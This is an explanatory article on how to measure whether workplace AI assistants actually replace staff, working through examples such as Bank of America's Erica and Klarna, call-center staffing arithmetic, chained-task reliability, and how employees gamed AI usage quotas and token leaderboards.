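# Measuring Whether Workplace AI Assistants Replace Staff

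## What it means for an assistant to replace staff

A workplace AI assistant is a program that takes requests in ordinary language and does office work, such as answering a customer's question, unlocking a laptop, drafting a letter or writing code. Some assistants serve employees and others deal with customers. Older ones match each request to a prepared answer, while many that companies have built since late 2022 use large language models, which generate a new answer every time. Employers now often describe these programs as equivalent to a number of staff, and some cite them when they cut posts or stop hiring.

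Bank of America's leaders told investors that the bank's assistant, Erica, "is doing the work of 11,000 people", according to American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people*. The bank employs about 213,000 people. Customers interact with Erica two million times a day. Erica is an older kind of assistant that matches each request to one of more than 700 prepared answers and workflows, and the bank has deliberately kept language models out of it.

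Two million interactions a day shared among 11,000 people is about 180 each, or a little over two and a half minutes per interaction in an eight-hour shift. That is a believable length for a short call about a lost card, but the figure works only if every interaction replaces something a person would have handled. Brian Moynihan, the bank's chief executive, assumes this in Fox Business' *Bank of America CEO*, where he says that each one "would've been a phone call or a visit to a branch or something else". Yet American Banker reports that about 60% of the time customers don't begin with a question. They go to Erica's home page, which shows notices such as a rise in the month's spending, and few people would have phoned the bank to ask about that. If only the other 40% replaced calls, the same division gives 4,400 people. The bank may have reached its number some other way, and 4,400 is no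 better supported than 11,000, but the estimate changes by thousands depending on an assumption that nobody has checked.

Small (2026), in *Bank of America’s CEO Told Employees ‘You Don’t Have to Worry’*, reported a much smaller number, saying that Moynihan had credited AI with removing 1,000 positions through attrition, meaning the bank did not refill posts as people left. Both figures could be right, since they count different things.

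### Tasks, jobs and posts

Assistants take over tasks, which are pieces of work with a recognizable result, such as unlocking an employee's laptop. A job is the bundle of tasks that an employer gives to one worker. A post is a place on the staff for one person to do that job. The employer can fill a post, leave it empty or abolish it, and announcements of cuts concern posts rather than tasks.

An AI assistant can take over a task without replacing the staff who did it. In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes a product design team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The team used to write short pieces of website copy, including the greetings on Claude's home page. In spring 2026 it began to use AI for the copy. The team stayed, but its members' jobs changed to writing prompts and tests for Claude.

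Managers use the full-time equivalent (FTE), the hours of one full-time post, to express hours saved as a number of staff. This blurs the difference between saving time and replacing staff. Suppose that 75 people each save half an hour a week and that a full-time week is 37.5 hours. Together they have saved one FTE, but all 75 are still employed, and if one left, the others would have to take on 37 hours of that person's weekly work between them.

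Economists explain the bundling of tasks into jobs by a trade-off. Dividing work finely lets people specialize, but someone must then coordinate the pieces. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) applies this to AI: it can take over one task and leave a narrower human job when the ties between tasks are weak, but the job tends to stay whole when they are strong. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) gives the trade-off a mathematical form. A firm can divide three sequential tasks into one job, three jobs, or two jobs, with the middle task joined to either the first or the last. If AI takes over the first task and a person only checks the result, that person needs less skill, so time spent on hand-offs costs less. This weakens one reason to join the first task to the second. But the lower skill requirement also makes a broad job cheaper to keep. So even in theory, the loss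 of a task does not determine what happens to the job.

How far AI can replace staff in a real workforce depends on task heterogeneity, which is how much AI's ability varies between the tasks in one job. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025, revised August 2026) measured it for the UK Civil Service in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*. They extracted 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 job advertisements and had eight AI models estimate how much of each task current AI could perform, from 0 to 1. The average role scored 0.363, but most roles mixed work that AI could do with work that it could not. About 65% of the variation in scores lay between tasks in the same role, while profession and grade together explained 4%. The average score therefore doesn't show how many civil servants AI could replace, even though multiplying it by the 491,710 full-time equivalent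 staff in the departments covered gives about 178,000.

Ledingham and colleagues singled out a group of "displacement" roles, whose tasks have high and similar scores. The group totals 30,730 FTE, but that size follows from its definition. They took the quarter of roles with the highest average score and, within it, the quarter with the least variation, which yields a sixteenth of any workforce. Even in this group the average score is 0.48, so by the models' estimates about half of the work would remain.

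### Assistance and substitution

Assistance means that AI helps a worker who still does the task and is responsible for it. For example, a version of Bank of America's Erica shows call-center staff why a customer is calling and gathers the account details. Substitution means that an organization delivers the same output at the same quality with fewer human hours, counting all the human work involved. Assistance can lead to substitution, if a team that works faster shrinks and keeps the same output, or it can lead to more output. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that the company produced more code per person and closed more sales per representative as AI agents spread. Agents are assistants that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. These were productivity gains at a company that was still growing.

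The phrase "all the human work involved" matters because it includes the work of maintaining the assistant. People write the roughly 10,000 answers in the library that supports the bank's financial advisers, and they refresh them every year. The bank has updated Erica itself 75,000 times, with linguists, developers, lawyers and compliance staff on the team. A labor account, a tally of all the human hours needed to deliver an output, would compare those hours with the calls avoided. The balance may well be favorable for Erica, given the volume, but it might not be for a small firm with the same upkeep.

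### Five links between a tool and a post

To say that an assistant does the work of so many people is to rely on a chain of five statements:

1. People use the tool.
2. Using it saves time.
3. The time saved removes work that staff would otherwise have done.
4. The removed work adds up to whole posts.
5. Output and quality hold.

Any of them can fail while the others are true.

Use of the assistant is the easiest part to take for granted. Much of the public discussion relies on exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) points out that such measures do not establish whether a firm will adopt the technology, whether it will give a particular task to it, or whether a worker will lose a job. Records of use can also be incomplete. About 97% of Bank of America's employees have tried the internal version of Erica at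 least once, but that figure does not show how much of their work they do with it.

Some of the time an assistant saves can be lost even where use is heavy, because someone has to write the request, wait, read the result and correct it. At Anthropic, agents' working hours outnumbered employees' by six to one in August 2026, yet Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck, since reading everything their agents produce would take non-technical staff half the working week. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports from the same study that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a human, and that the share of sessions employees spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. An hour of agent work therefore can't be counted as an hour that a person would have worked. The same caution applies to OpenAI's count of 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday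 in its research teams, reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, and both companies sell the agents they are counting.

Even if an assistant does save time, that time may fill up with other work. Ledingham and colleagues asked a language model to redesign 10,000 civil service roles by handing suitable tasks to AI. Two-thirds of the replacement tasks it proposed were reviewing or checking AI output. Where the changes freed time, they freed an average of about 2.7 hours a week, and the model filled most of it with routine reporting and monitoring. No department has carried out these proposals, but a busy manager might make similar ones. In customer service, the work may come back. A containment rate is the share of contacts that end without reaching a human, whether or not the problem was solved. For the bank's corporate chat service, it is about 43%.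 If a client gives up and phones the next day, that is a repeat contact, and the work has been delayed by a day rather than removed.

The fourth link, from removed work to whole posts, fails where the removed work is in fragments, like the half-hours above, or where someone must cover the phones however quiet they are. It also fails because residual cases, the ones left for people after AI has taken those it can handle, tend to be long. At Klarna, a Swedish payments company, an assistant took two-thirds of customer chats, but the number of agents needed fell by less than a third, from 3,000 to "a little more than 2,000", as its chief executive put it in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*.

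Quality is the last condition and usually takes the longest to observe. Hari Gopalkrishnan, Bank of America's technology chief, told American Banker that language models that are right 98% of the time are not good enough for a bank's customers. At two million interactions a day, a 2% error rate would mean 40,000 mistakes daily. Quality can also change after testing, as customers bring new questions or the easy cases disappear from the workload. An employer who cuts jobs based on the first month's figures has not yet observed whether quality will last.

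### The missing comparison

Every link depends on a comparison with what would have happened without the tool, which economists call the counterfactual and nobody can observe directly. Bank of America says that calls to its internal help desk have dropped 55% and attributes the drop to Erica. But the bank began to adapt Erica for employees during the pandemic, when they were at home and calling about video meetings. Some of those calls would have stopped anyway once people had learned the software. Klarna's chief executive reported a $40 million saving, which was the gap between what the company had budgeted for its customer service suppliers and what it would now pay them. A budget is a forecast, so if Klarna's was too high, the reported saving would overstate the tool's effect.

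One way researchers can supply the comparison is a randomized trial, in which they draw lots to decide who gets the assistant. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in skill, motivation and other respects, so any later difference between them must come from the tool or from chance. This removes the selection effect, the distortion that arises because the people, tasks or firms that use AI differ from those that do not. But trials usually measure speed and quality on particular tasks, over weeks or months, among workers who keep their posts throughout. A trial can therefore provide strong evidence that a tool saves time without showing whether any post disappears. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found productivity gains of 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments, which take place in real workplaces.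 Gains were generally lower still in natural experiments, where circumstances rather than researchers determine who gets the tool. Over 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, and gains tended to be smaller in studies that came closer to ordinary work.

Companies aren't randomly assigned to adopt AI, so researchers studying staffing numbers often use difference-in-differences, which compares how an outcome changed among adopters with how it changed among similar non-adopters over the same period. Suppose that firms with an assistant went from 100 service staff to 92 over two years, while comparable firms without one went from 100 to 97. The method assumes that adopters would otherwise have followed the same path as non-adopters, so three of the eight lost posts would have gone anyway and the estimated effect is a loss of five. If companies that were already planning to shrink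 are also the ones that buy assistants, the estimate will wrongly include cuts that would have happened without the software. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved together before adoption, which supports the assumption but can't prove that they would have continued to do so.

In a survey, people estimate for themselves what would have happened without the assistant. An employee might estimate how long a report would have taken, and an executive might judge whether a hiring freeze was due to AI. Surveys are quick and can cover motives, which payroll data do not contain, but respondents have not seen the alternative either. Interviews have the same limit. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but reduced hiring. This suggests looking for effects in hiring, since a job that is never advertised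 leaves no redundancy notice. But the interviewees all worked for one vendor's customers and had to guess how many people they would otherwise have hired.

### The age of the tools

Each result also has a vintage, meaning the period and the generation of AI tools that the study observed. Most of the published field evidence covers tools from 2023 to 2025, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger. Most of the experiments that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed in September 2025 used GPT-based chatbots or coding aids that answered one request at a time. At Anthropic, agents' hours did not exceed employees' hours until March 2026.

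Ledingham and colleagues tested how much their scores depend on the model generation. They had earlier versions of two of their models score the same tasks from 10,000 advertisements. The older versions put the share that AI could perform about 0.1 lower, against an average task score of 0.39. The ranking of roles also changed. Role scores from the older and newer versions correlated at 0.54 for one model and only 0.36 for the other, whereas scores from two current models from different companies correlated at 0.68. These scores are models' estimates of what AI can do, which are weaker evidence than measured performance, but they suggest that an old study can be wrong about which jobs are affected as well as about how much.

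What matters is when the workers used the tool, which can be two years before a study is published. A trial from 2023 that found a modest time saving does not show that today's saving is modest. Readers can't simply scale up the old result either, because a faster tool produces more for people to read and check, and whether saved time leads to fewer staff depends more on managers, customers and how jobs are organized than on the model. Recent announcements can also rest on old technology. The 11,000 figure for Erica is based on a system of prepared answers, so it is a poor guide to how many calls a language model of late 2026 could take from the same call center.

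## How hours saved turn into posts saved

When a company says AI now handles half of its customers' calls, it is reporting a share of cases. To estimate how many posts that saves, it must convert cases into working hours and hours into staff, and the saving usually shrinks along the way. Anyone can do these conversions on paper, but the results are accounting and theory rather than measured effects. They show which quantities an employer would need to know before cutting posts, and how much the estimate changes when one of them does.

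### From cases to hours

A call center that receives 100 calls an hour, averaging six minutes each, has 600 minutes, or 10 staff-hours, of work every hour. If the company installs an assistant that closes half of the calls, the containment rate, a, is 0.5, and a fraction 1 − a of the calls remains for people.

The calls left for people tend to be long. Let k be their average length divided by the old average for all calls. If they average 8.4 minutes and the old average was 6, k is 1.4, and fifty of them take 7 hours. The company has then saved 30% of the hours, not 50%.

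Some of the calls that the assistant closed will come back. If one in ten does, and a person then needs 8.4 minutes to deal with it, the five returning calls add 0.7 hours. Rework, r, is this time as a share of the old 10 hours, which is 0.07. People also have to check samples of the assistant's answers and update them when a price or a rule changes. If that takes half an hour for every hour the center is open, checking and upkeep, u, come to 0.05. The fraction of human hours saved is then:

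1 − (1 − a)k − r − u = 1 − (0.5 × 1.4) − 0.07 − 0.05 = 0.18

The work falls from 10 hours to 8.2, so an assistant that automates 50% of the calls saves 18% of the labor. The inputs are illustrative, though a trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba did measure escalations and repeat contacts. The saving depends heavily on k. It would be 31% if the remaining calls averaged 7 minutes, and zero if they averaged about 10.4 minutes.

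Two things can raise k. The assistant may have taken the short calls and left the ones that were always long. In the example, if the harder half of the calls took 8.4 minutes all along, the half that the assistant closed had averaged only 3.6. The same call can also take longer than it used to, because the person who picks it up halfway has to find out what the customer has already tried. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, a theoretical paper, treats this extra work as a general consequence of dividing work, since whoever receives a task must reconstruct what came before it. An assistant that hands over a good summary could make the call shorter instead.

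*The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) separates the share of cases an AI closes from the share of hours it saves, in a labor account for the reviews that large companies hold before they buy or build software. Suppose an AI closes 80% of cases, and the 20% left to people always took twice the average time. Those remaining cases made up 40% of the old hours. If each now takes 50% longer, people still work 60% of the old hours. The AI therefore saves at most 40%, before subtracting time spent on checking and upkeep.

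A containment rate therefore can't be converted into hours unless we know which cases the assistant closed. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) models a service in which every request goes to a chatbot first and staff handle the ones it fails to resolve. The work left for staff is the sum, over all types of request, of arrivals times the chatbot's failure rate times the human time per case. In the call center, an assistant with a 50% containment rate would leave 7 hours of work if it closed all the 3.6-minute calls, but 5 hours if it closed half of the short calls and half of the long ones.

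Upkeep differs from the other terms because much of it doesn't depend on volume. Canale illustrates this with an invented team that does 100 reviews a month at 24 hours each. Ninety-five are of software the company builds, and five are of software it connects to other systems. With AI, each kind needs 66 hours of upkeep a month. Human work on the 95 reviews falls from 2,280 hours to 820, but work on the other five rises from 120 hours to 174 because upkeep adds about 13 hours to each review. The team still needs far fewer hours overall, so the total alone would not show that AI had made one kind of review more laborious.

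### From hours to people on shift

If the calls need 10 staff-hours of work per hour, 10 people cannot keep up, because calls arrive irregularly and an idle minute during a lull can't be saved for the next rush. The queue would, on average, keep growing. A center therefore needs spare staff, and usually works out how many with the Erlang C formula. *Telephone Call Centers*, a 2003 review by Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, sets out the version that managers use for each half-hour of the day.

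Let R be the load, the hours of calls that arrive per hour, and N the number of people answering. The formula gives C, the chance that a new caller finds everyone busy:

W = (R^N / N!) × N / (N − R)

C = W / (1 + R + R²/2! + … + R^(N−1)/(N−1)! + W)

Each term in the second denominator is the relative weight of one situation: no calls in progress, one call, two calls, and so on up to N − 1. W is the combined weight of all the situations in which everyone is busy, whether or not others are already waiting. C is therefore the share of time in which a caller has to wait. The share of callers who get an answer within a time T, when calls last S on average, is:

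1 − C × e^(−(N − R)T/S)

Call centers commonly aim to answer 80% of calls within 20 seconds. Koole and Mandelbaum (2002), in *Queueing Models of Call Centers*, call this an industry standard and say they know of no justification for those numbers. With a load of 10 and 14 people on duty, 17% of callers have to wait (C = 0.17), and 80% of those are still waiting after 20 seconds. About 14% of all callers therefore wait too long and 86% are answered in time, which meets the target. With 13 people, only 76% would be answered in time.

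| Situation | Calls per hour for people | Average minutes | Load | People needed | Answered in 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 100 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 14 | 86% |
| AI closes half, the rest are average | 50 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 8 | 86% |
| AI closes half, the rest are harder | 50 | 8.4 | 7.0 | 10 | 80% |
| The same, with returning calls | 55 | 8.4 | 7.7 | 11 | 82% |

Each row gives the fewest people who can meet the target, so the center goes from 14 people on the phones to 11, plus the half-hour of upkeep done elsewhere. A manager who heard "50% automated" and cut the shift to seven would have fewer people than hours of calls, and the queue would never clear.

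Even in the second row, where the remaining calls are no harder than before, halving the load does not halve the staff. The center had four spare people for a load of 10 and still needs three spare people for a load of 5, because irregular arrivals matter more in a small operation. By the same calculation, a center with 1,000 six-minute calls an hour goes from 109 people to 57, a cut of 48%, while a help desk with 10 such calls an hour goes from three to two, a cut of a third. A result from a very large center will overstate what a small help desk can save.

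Gans and colleagues note that the formula simplifies by assuming that calls arrive at a steady average rate within each half-hour, that they are answered in order, and that nobody hangs up or tries again later. Real callers do hang up, which shortens the queue, so the formula tends to overestimate the staff needed. This error affects the estimates from both before and after the assistant is introduced, so the comparison is probably more reliable than either estimate alone. For written contacts such as emails, which can wait until somebody is free, the number of staff needed follows the hours of work much more closely.

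A short wait is also weak evidence that a smaller team is coping. Koole and Mandelbaum point out that calls may be answered quickly but kept short, leaving problems unsolved so that customers call again. A center can meet its 20-second target in the month after a staff cut and still get more calls the next month because of problems it didn't solve.

The number of people needed on shift still has to be converted into a number of posts. In a scheduling example from Gans and colleagues, each person takes calls for seven hours of a nine-hour working day, and the center is open for eleven hours. If it needed 14 people taking calls throughout the day, it would have to employ at least 22, and if it needed 11, at least 18. These figures assume steady demand, but most centers have peaks.

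Posts also come in whole numbers, as Canale notes, so headcount changes only when the required hours cross a threshold. Savings scattered across several teams remove no post unless the company moves tasks between them. Ledingham and colleagues simulated this kind of reorganization by having a language model redesign 80 civil service teams and reduce their headcount. The model mainly merged overlapping roles. The number of distinct roles fell by 17.7% and headcount by 6.4%, with the losses in junior and middle grades. The simulation doesn't show whether the merged roles would be manageable.

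### Work that comes in sequences

The call-center arithmetic assumes that closing one call has no effect on the next. Much office work is instead a sequence of steps, in which a mistake at one step spoils the later ones. If an AI gets each of six steps right 95% of the time, and its failures are independent, it will complete the whole sequence correctly only about 74% of the time.

Canale tested this on DGF-Bench, a set of 300 invented software projects. Each project goes through five or six reviews, called gates, such as legal, security and architecture. At each gate, an AI model had to return the correct decision, findings, required actions and quoted evidence. It completed a project's route only if it passed every gate.

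| Model | Single gates passed | Whole routes passed | Routes expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95% | 77% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83% | 42% | 36% |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 74% | 25% | 19% |

The last column shows the average gate rate multiplied by itself five or six times. Canale warns against this shortcut. The models did somewhat better than it predicts because their failures clustered in the same projects, but the drop from gate to route is still large.

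Strict marking explains part of it. Gemini reached the right decision at every gate, and all 85 of its failures concerned the evidence it quoted. When Canale accepted quotations that differed only in field order or number format, Gemini's route rate rose to 95%, but DeepSeek's rose only to 28%. The test was also easier than real work in one respect, because the models received each project's facts in structured form and the company's policies as executable rules. An ordinary program that applied those rules passed all 1,700 gates. Nobody recorded human hours, so the benchmark can't show a saving. It does show why a score per step is a poor guide to staffing, because if a quarter of the completed files contain a fault and nobody knows which, a person has to read them all.

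How long that reading takes depends on where in the sequence it happens. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* models a worker who can hand several consecutive steps, called a chain, to AI and check only the last result. One check covers the whole chain, but the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If the check fails, the worker runs the whole chain again, so the expected time is the time for one check divided by the chance that the chain succeeds.

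One of the paper's examples has four steps, with times that can be read as minutes. Two steps suit AI fairly well. Each takes 8 minutes by hand and 6 to check, and the AI succeeds 70% of the time. The other two suit it badly. Each takes 6 minutes by hand and 3.5 to check, and the AI succeeds 30% of the time. None of the four is worth giving to AI on its own. Even one of the better steps would take 6/0.7, or about 8.6 minutes, of prompting and checking, against 8 by hand. If the good and bad steps alternate, the worker does everything by hand in 28 minutes. If the two good steps are next to each other, the AI can do both in a chain with one check. The chain takes 6/0.49, or about 12.2 minutes, instead of 16, so the total falls to 24.2 minutes.

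The two workflows would get the same exposure score, since they contain the same steps. The difference in savings grows as AI improves. If its success rate on the suitable steps rose from 70% to 90%, then by the same arithmetic the saving would be 31% when those steps are adjacent and about 10% when they alternate. The paper also reports some support from data on how people use Claude. Among workflows with the same share of suitable steps, people hand less of the work to AI when those steps are scattered.

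The model favors AI by assuming that checking a long chain of steps takes no longer than checking one. Someone who reviews a finished report has more to verify if AI also gathered the data and ran the analysis. The model also assumes that the worker notices every failure, but in practice some errors get through and have to be fixed later.

Chains explain why automation may stall at particular steps. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, ask what happens to the worker's time when it does. (This is the economist Joshua Gans, not the Noah Gans of the call-center review.) Their model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In it, the qualities of all the tasks in a job multiply, so one task done badly ruins the product. A worker divides a fixed number of hours between the tasks, and when a machine takes one over, the hours spent on it go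 to the rest.

Suppose a worker splits a 40-hour week evenly among five tasks, and a machine takes over one of them. The worker now has ten hours instead of eight for each of the remaining four. If quality rises in proportion to time, each of those tasks improves by 25%. If the value of the output is the product of the quality of each task, it rises by a factor of 1.25⁴, or about 2.4. It would still rise if the machine did its task slightly less than half as well as the worker did. The employer has automated a fifth of the job but has no post to cut and has good reason to keep the worker.

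That factor depends on a strong assumption. A letter that gets 25% more time is seldom 25% better, and even if it were, many employers would not pay for the improvement. Call center staff could similarly use their quieter hours to spend longer with each customer, which would raise k and reduce the measured saving but might improve service. Where extra time adds little, the employer has more reason to use the saving to cut staff hours.

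Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores, which add up task by task, overstate how many workers AI will displace when tasks depend on one another in this way. Some jobs are still at risk. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a newsletter article based on the model, aleximas argues that the number of tasks in a job matters as much as the average score. An employer that automates one task out of twenty still needs a person for the other nineteen, and saves the whole salary only when the last task is automated. Employers therefore have most to gain from automating the last task, which may be why a job could go through years of partial automation without losing any posts and then lose many at once. A call-center post that involves only answering one type of question is closer to being eliminated than one that also covers complaints, sales and training.

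### When cheaper work leads to more of it

So far the amount of work has been fixed at 100 calls an hour or one finished report. If AI makes the output cheaper, customers may want more of it, and the company may need as many people as before or more. Economists measure the customers' response with the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. In the newsletter post's example, a firm's 10 workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker can then make ten and customers still want ten in total, the firm needs one worker. If the lower price brings in orders for more than 100 a day, it has to hire.

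As a rule of thumb, employment rises if the elasticity is above one and falls if it is below. This assumes that the price falls as fast as the labor needed for each unit, which rarely happens. Suppose the call center belongs to an outsourcing firm that sells call handling to other companies. It now needs 18% fewer hours per call, so it would have to handle 22% more calls to keep all its staff busy. But Gans and colleagues put staff salaries at 60–70% of a call center's operating costs, so an 18% saving on labor lowers the total cost by only about 12%, and by less once the firm has paid for the AI. Its customers would have to respond to a price cut of 12% or less by buying 22% more.

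Demand for support can grow even at a company that answers its own customers, which has no price to cut and does not want more calls. A chatbot that replies at once attracts questions that nobody would have waited on the phone to ask. If 20 such questions arrive each hour on top of the original 100 calls, and the assistant closes all of them, it now closes 70 contacts out of 120 instead of 50 out of 100. The containment rate rises from 50% to 58%, but the staff have as much work as before. To find the saving, the company would need to compare the hours its staff worked with the hours the original 100 calls used to take, neither of which the containment rate measures.

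High automation rates have coexisted with rising employment before. Gans and colleagues reported in 2003 that customers of many banking call centers completed roughly 80% of calls through an automated phone menu, without speaking to anyone. They also cited an estimate that 1.55 million people worked in American call centers in 1999 and that the number was growing by more than 8% a year. These figures cover different groups of call centers and don't show that menus created jobs. Employment also grew for other reasons, including the spread of toll-free numbers and telephone sales, and language models can handle far more kinds of request than a menu could. But a 2003 forecast of job losses based on the 80% figure would have been wrong about the direction of employment.

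## What usage records and self-reported time savings show

Few employers keep the labor account that these calculations require, but almost all have the records that the software produces automatically. They know how many seats, or single-employee licenses, they have bought. They can count messages, weekly active users (employees who sent the assistant at least one message that week), and tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads or writes, each about three-quarters of a word long). These records are cheap to collect and don't depend on anyone's memory.

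Usage records don't show which employees AI could replace, even among the heaviest users. The same message count could come from an employee whose assistant does work that the employer could stop paying a person for, or from one whose assistant makes them better at a job that still needs doing.

### Who uses an assistant, and for what

In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied the records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the centrally managed version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to organizations. All five researchers work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors. They examined 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organizations, six months after each had adopted the product, and matched users to job titles where they could. For 973 of these organizations, an automated classifier sorted 8.7 million messages into 60 kinds of task.

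At the average organization, managers and directors made up 24% of weekly active users, executives about 10%, and early-career workers and trainees 7%. But early-career users sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm, while managers and executives sent fewer. Analysts and marketing staff were also heavy users.

The heavy use by junior staff could mean that AI is doing junior work, but it could equally mean that juniors have more to ask, or that drafting takes more messages than deciding. The researchers also did not know how many people each firm employed in each role, so they could not calculate the share of each role that uses the tool. If managers make up 24% of a firm's users, they are twice as likely as the average employee to use the tool if they are 12% of its staff, but much less likely if they are 40%. The records also leave out personal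 accounts, other companies' assistants and any software that a firm has built on OpenAI's models.

Use was spread over many kinds of work. In a given week, more than half of active users asked for help with documentation or technical writing, and nearly half with technical digital work. Large shares used the assistant for messages, research, planning, legal questions, data analysis or finance. Message volume was more concentrated, with writing and technical work taking the largest shares, but many small categories remained. Such scattered use saves small amounts of time that seldom add up to a whole job. Labor that could be removed would be easier to find where one team sends most of its messages about one task. Even there, the employer would need to know how long the task used to take, and Chatterji and colleagues did not measure output or time.

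Comparing firms with and without AI assistants doesn't isolate the assistants' effect. Among listed American companies, the median adopter had 2,934 employees and the median non-adopter had 424, so differences in their results may come from size or wealth.

### What AI could do and what people give it

Researchers can also check exposure scores against usage records. Anthropic's Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) took their exposure scores from early 2023 ratings of whether a language model could make a task at least twice as fast. They compared these with actual use, which they measured by matching conversations with Claude to a catalog of the tasks in about 800 American occupations.

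A feasible task counts as covered once Claude's traffic contains enough work-related use for that task. It gets full weight if people hand it over completely and half weight if they work on it with Claude. The researchers then average these weights across each occupation's tasks, counting each task in proportion to the time workers spend on it.

In computing and mathematical occupations, AI could speed up 94% of tasks, but observed use covered only 33%. Observed use was highest for programmers, at 75%, and was 67% for data entry clerks. About 30% of workers had jobs with no measurable use. Massenkoff and McCrory attribute the gap between feasible and observed use to model limits, legal constraints, and the need for particular software and human checks. For example, the 2023 ratings list authorizing drug refills as fully feasible, but the researchers had not observed Claude doing it.

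An employer who based staff cuts on the 94% would be assuming almost three times the use that Anthropic observed. The 33% is also an imperfect measure of how much computing work AI does. A task can count as covered even if most people in the occupation still do it by hand, which makes the figure too high. But the figure also leaves out tasks people give to other companies' models and gives joint work half weight, which makes it too low. If people used Claude as a helper on every task in an occupation, the score would be 50%. The feasibility ratings date from 2023, and today's agents can do things that the raters had no reason to consider.

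Surveys can reach workers who are missing from vendors' records. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) draws on face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, most of them conducted in the first half of 2024. Twelve percent used generative AI at work, with national figures ranging from under 3% to about a quarter. People in occupations more exposed to AI were much more likely to use it, and the link was stronger among those with degrees, more abstract work or a say in workplace decisions. Adoption had no detectable effect on whether workers reported changes in their tasks. The tools have improved a great deal since 2024, so this is weak evidence about the present, but it shows that use can spread for a while without visibly removing work.

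### When use becomes a target

Usage records become less reliable once employees know they are being judged on their usage. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *When Less Is More*, at a large Chinese medical-device company. In March 2025 the company opened an internal assistant to about 5,000 employees outside production. After a month only 14.8% of them had sent it a query, so counting everyone with access would have overstated the number of users almost sevenfold.

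The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target got a warning, and those who missed it repeatedly paid a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay. By the end of June, 59% had used the assistant at least once. The mandate introduced people to the tool, but most stopped once they met the target. Among employees who used it in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Activity more than doubled in the last days of each month. The researchers had the text of every query and classified 31% as exact repeats, personal or off-task.

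In July the head office sent a memo lowering the target to 100. Some branches treated the memo as binding and others as a suggestion, so they switched at different times, and 15 kept the old target for the rest of the year. This let the researchers use difference-in-differences, comparing branches that had switched with those that had not yet switched. The lower target cut use by about 29 queries per employee per month, or 30%. Repeated and off-task queries accounted for 26 of the 29. Useful queries fell by fewer than three, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

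If the company had credited every query with five minutes of saved work, 26 worthless queries a month from each of its 5,000 employees would have added 130,000 queries. These would have counted as about 10,800 saved hours, the monthly working time of some 67 full-time staff, although the queries saved no time and employees spent time typing them. Sales staff sold about 7% more after their branches switched to the lower target. That estimate is based on eight branches, and the data don't show whether the gain came from spending less time on the quota or from using the assistant better.

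Several technology companies had a less formal version of the same problem. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a leaderboard that a Meta employee built to rank the company's roughly 85,000 workers by the tokens they used. The total passed 60 trillion in 30 days, or about 700 million tokens per worker. That is more than half a billion words each, far more than anyone can read in a month, so almost all of it must have been text that only models handled. A token count is therefore a poor measure of how much work people did or avoided. The employee took the board down two days after the press reported on it, and Meta told Fortune (2026) that the company had not asked for this.

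At Amazon, employees admitted to 404 Media, a technology news site, that they had cheated to climb a similar leaderboard, one of them after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough. Amazon replied, according to Mediaweek, that a group of employees had built the board and that it "was never intended to promote the use of AI for usage's sake". The company has since closed it, and a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. These accounts rest largely on unnamed employees and show that gaming happened but not how common it was, so the Chinese study is more useful.

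ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026) reports that by July 2026 many companies had turned against rewarding high AI use. A consultant at Bain said that her large clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. Token spending is also a poor measure of labor saved, because it can rise when employees leave agents running on unneeded work and can fall without any loss of output when a company sends easy requests to cheaper models.

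### What a containment rate leaves out

The usual record for assistants that deal with customers is the containment rate, the share of contacts that end without reaching a human. It is popular partly because the software can calculate it from its own logs. A contact counts as contained whether the customer got the right answer, believed a wrong one, gave up, or closed the chat and phoned instead.

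The rate also depends on what the company counts as a contact. Suppose a customer with a billing error tries the chatbot three times without success and then phones. Three of the four contacts ended without a human, so the containment rate is 75%, but a person still had to handle the customer's one problem. An employer could avoid this by tracking problems instead of contacts, and counting a problem as removed from the staff's workload only if the customer did not reach a person about it within, say, two weeks. That count would still include problems that customers gave up on, even though the chatbot had not replaced staff in solving them.

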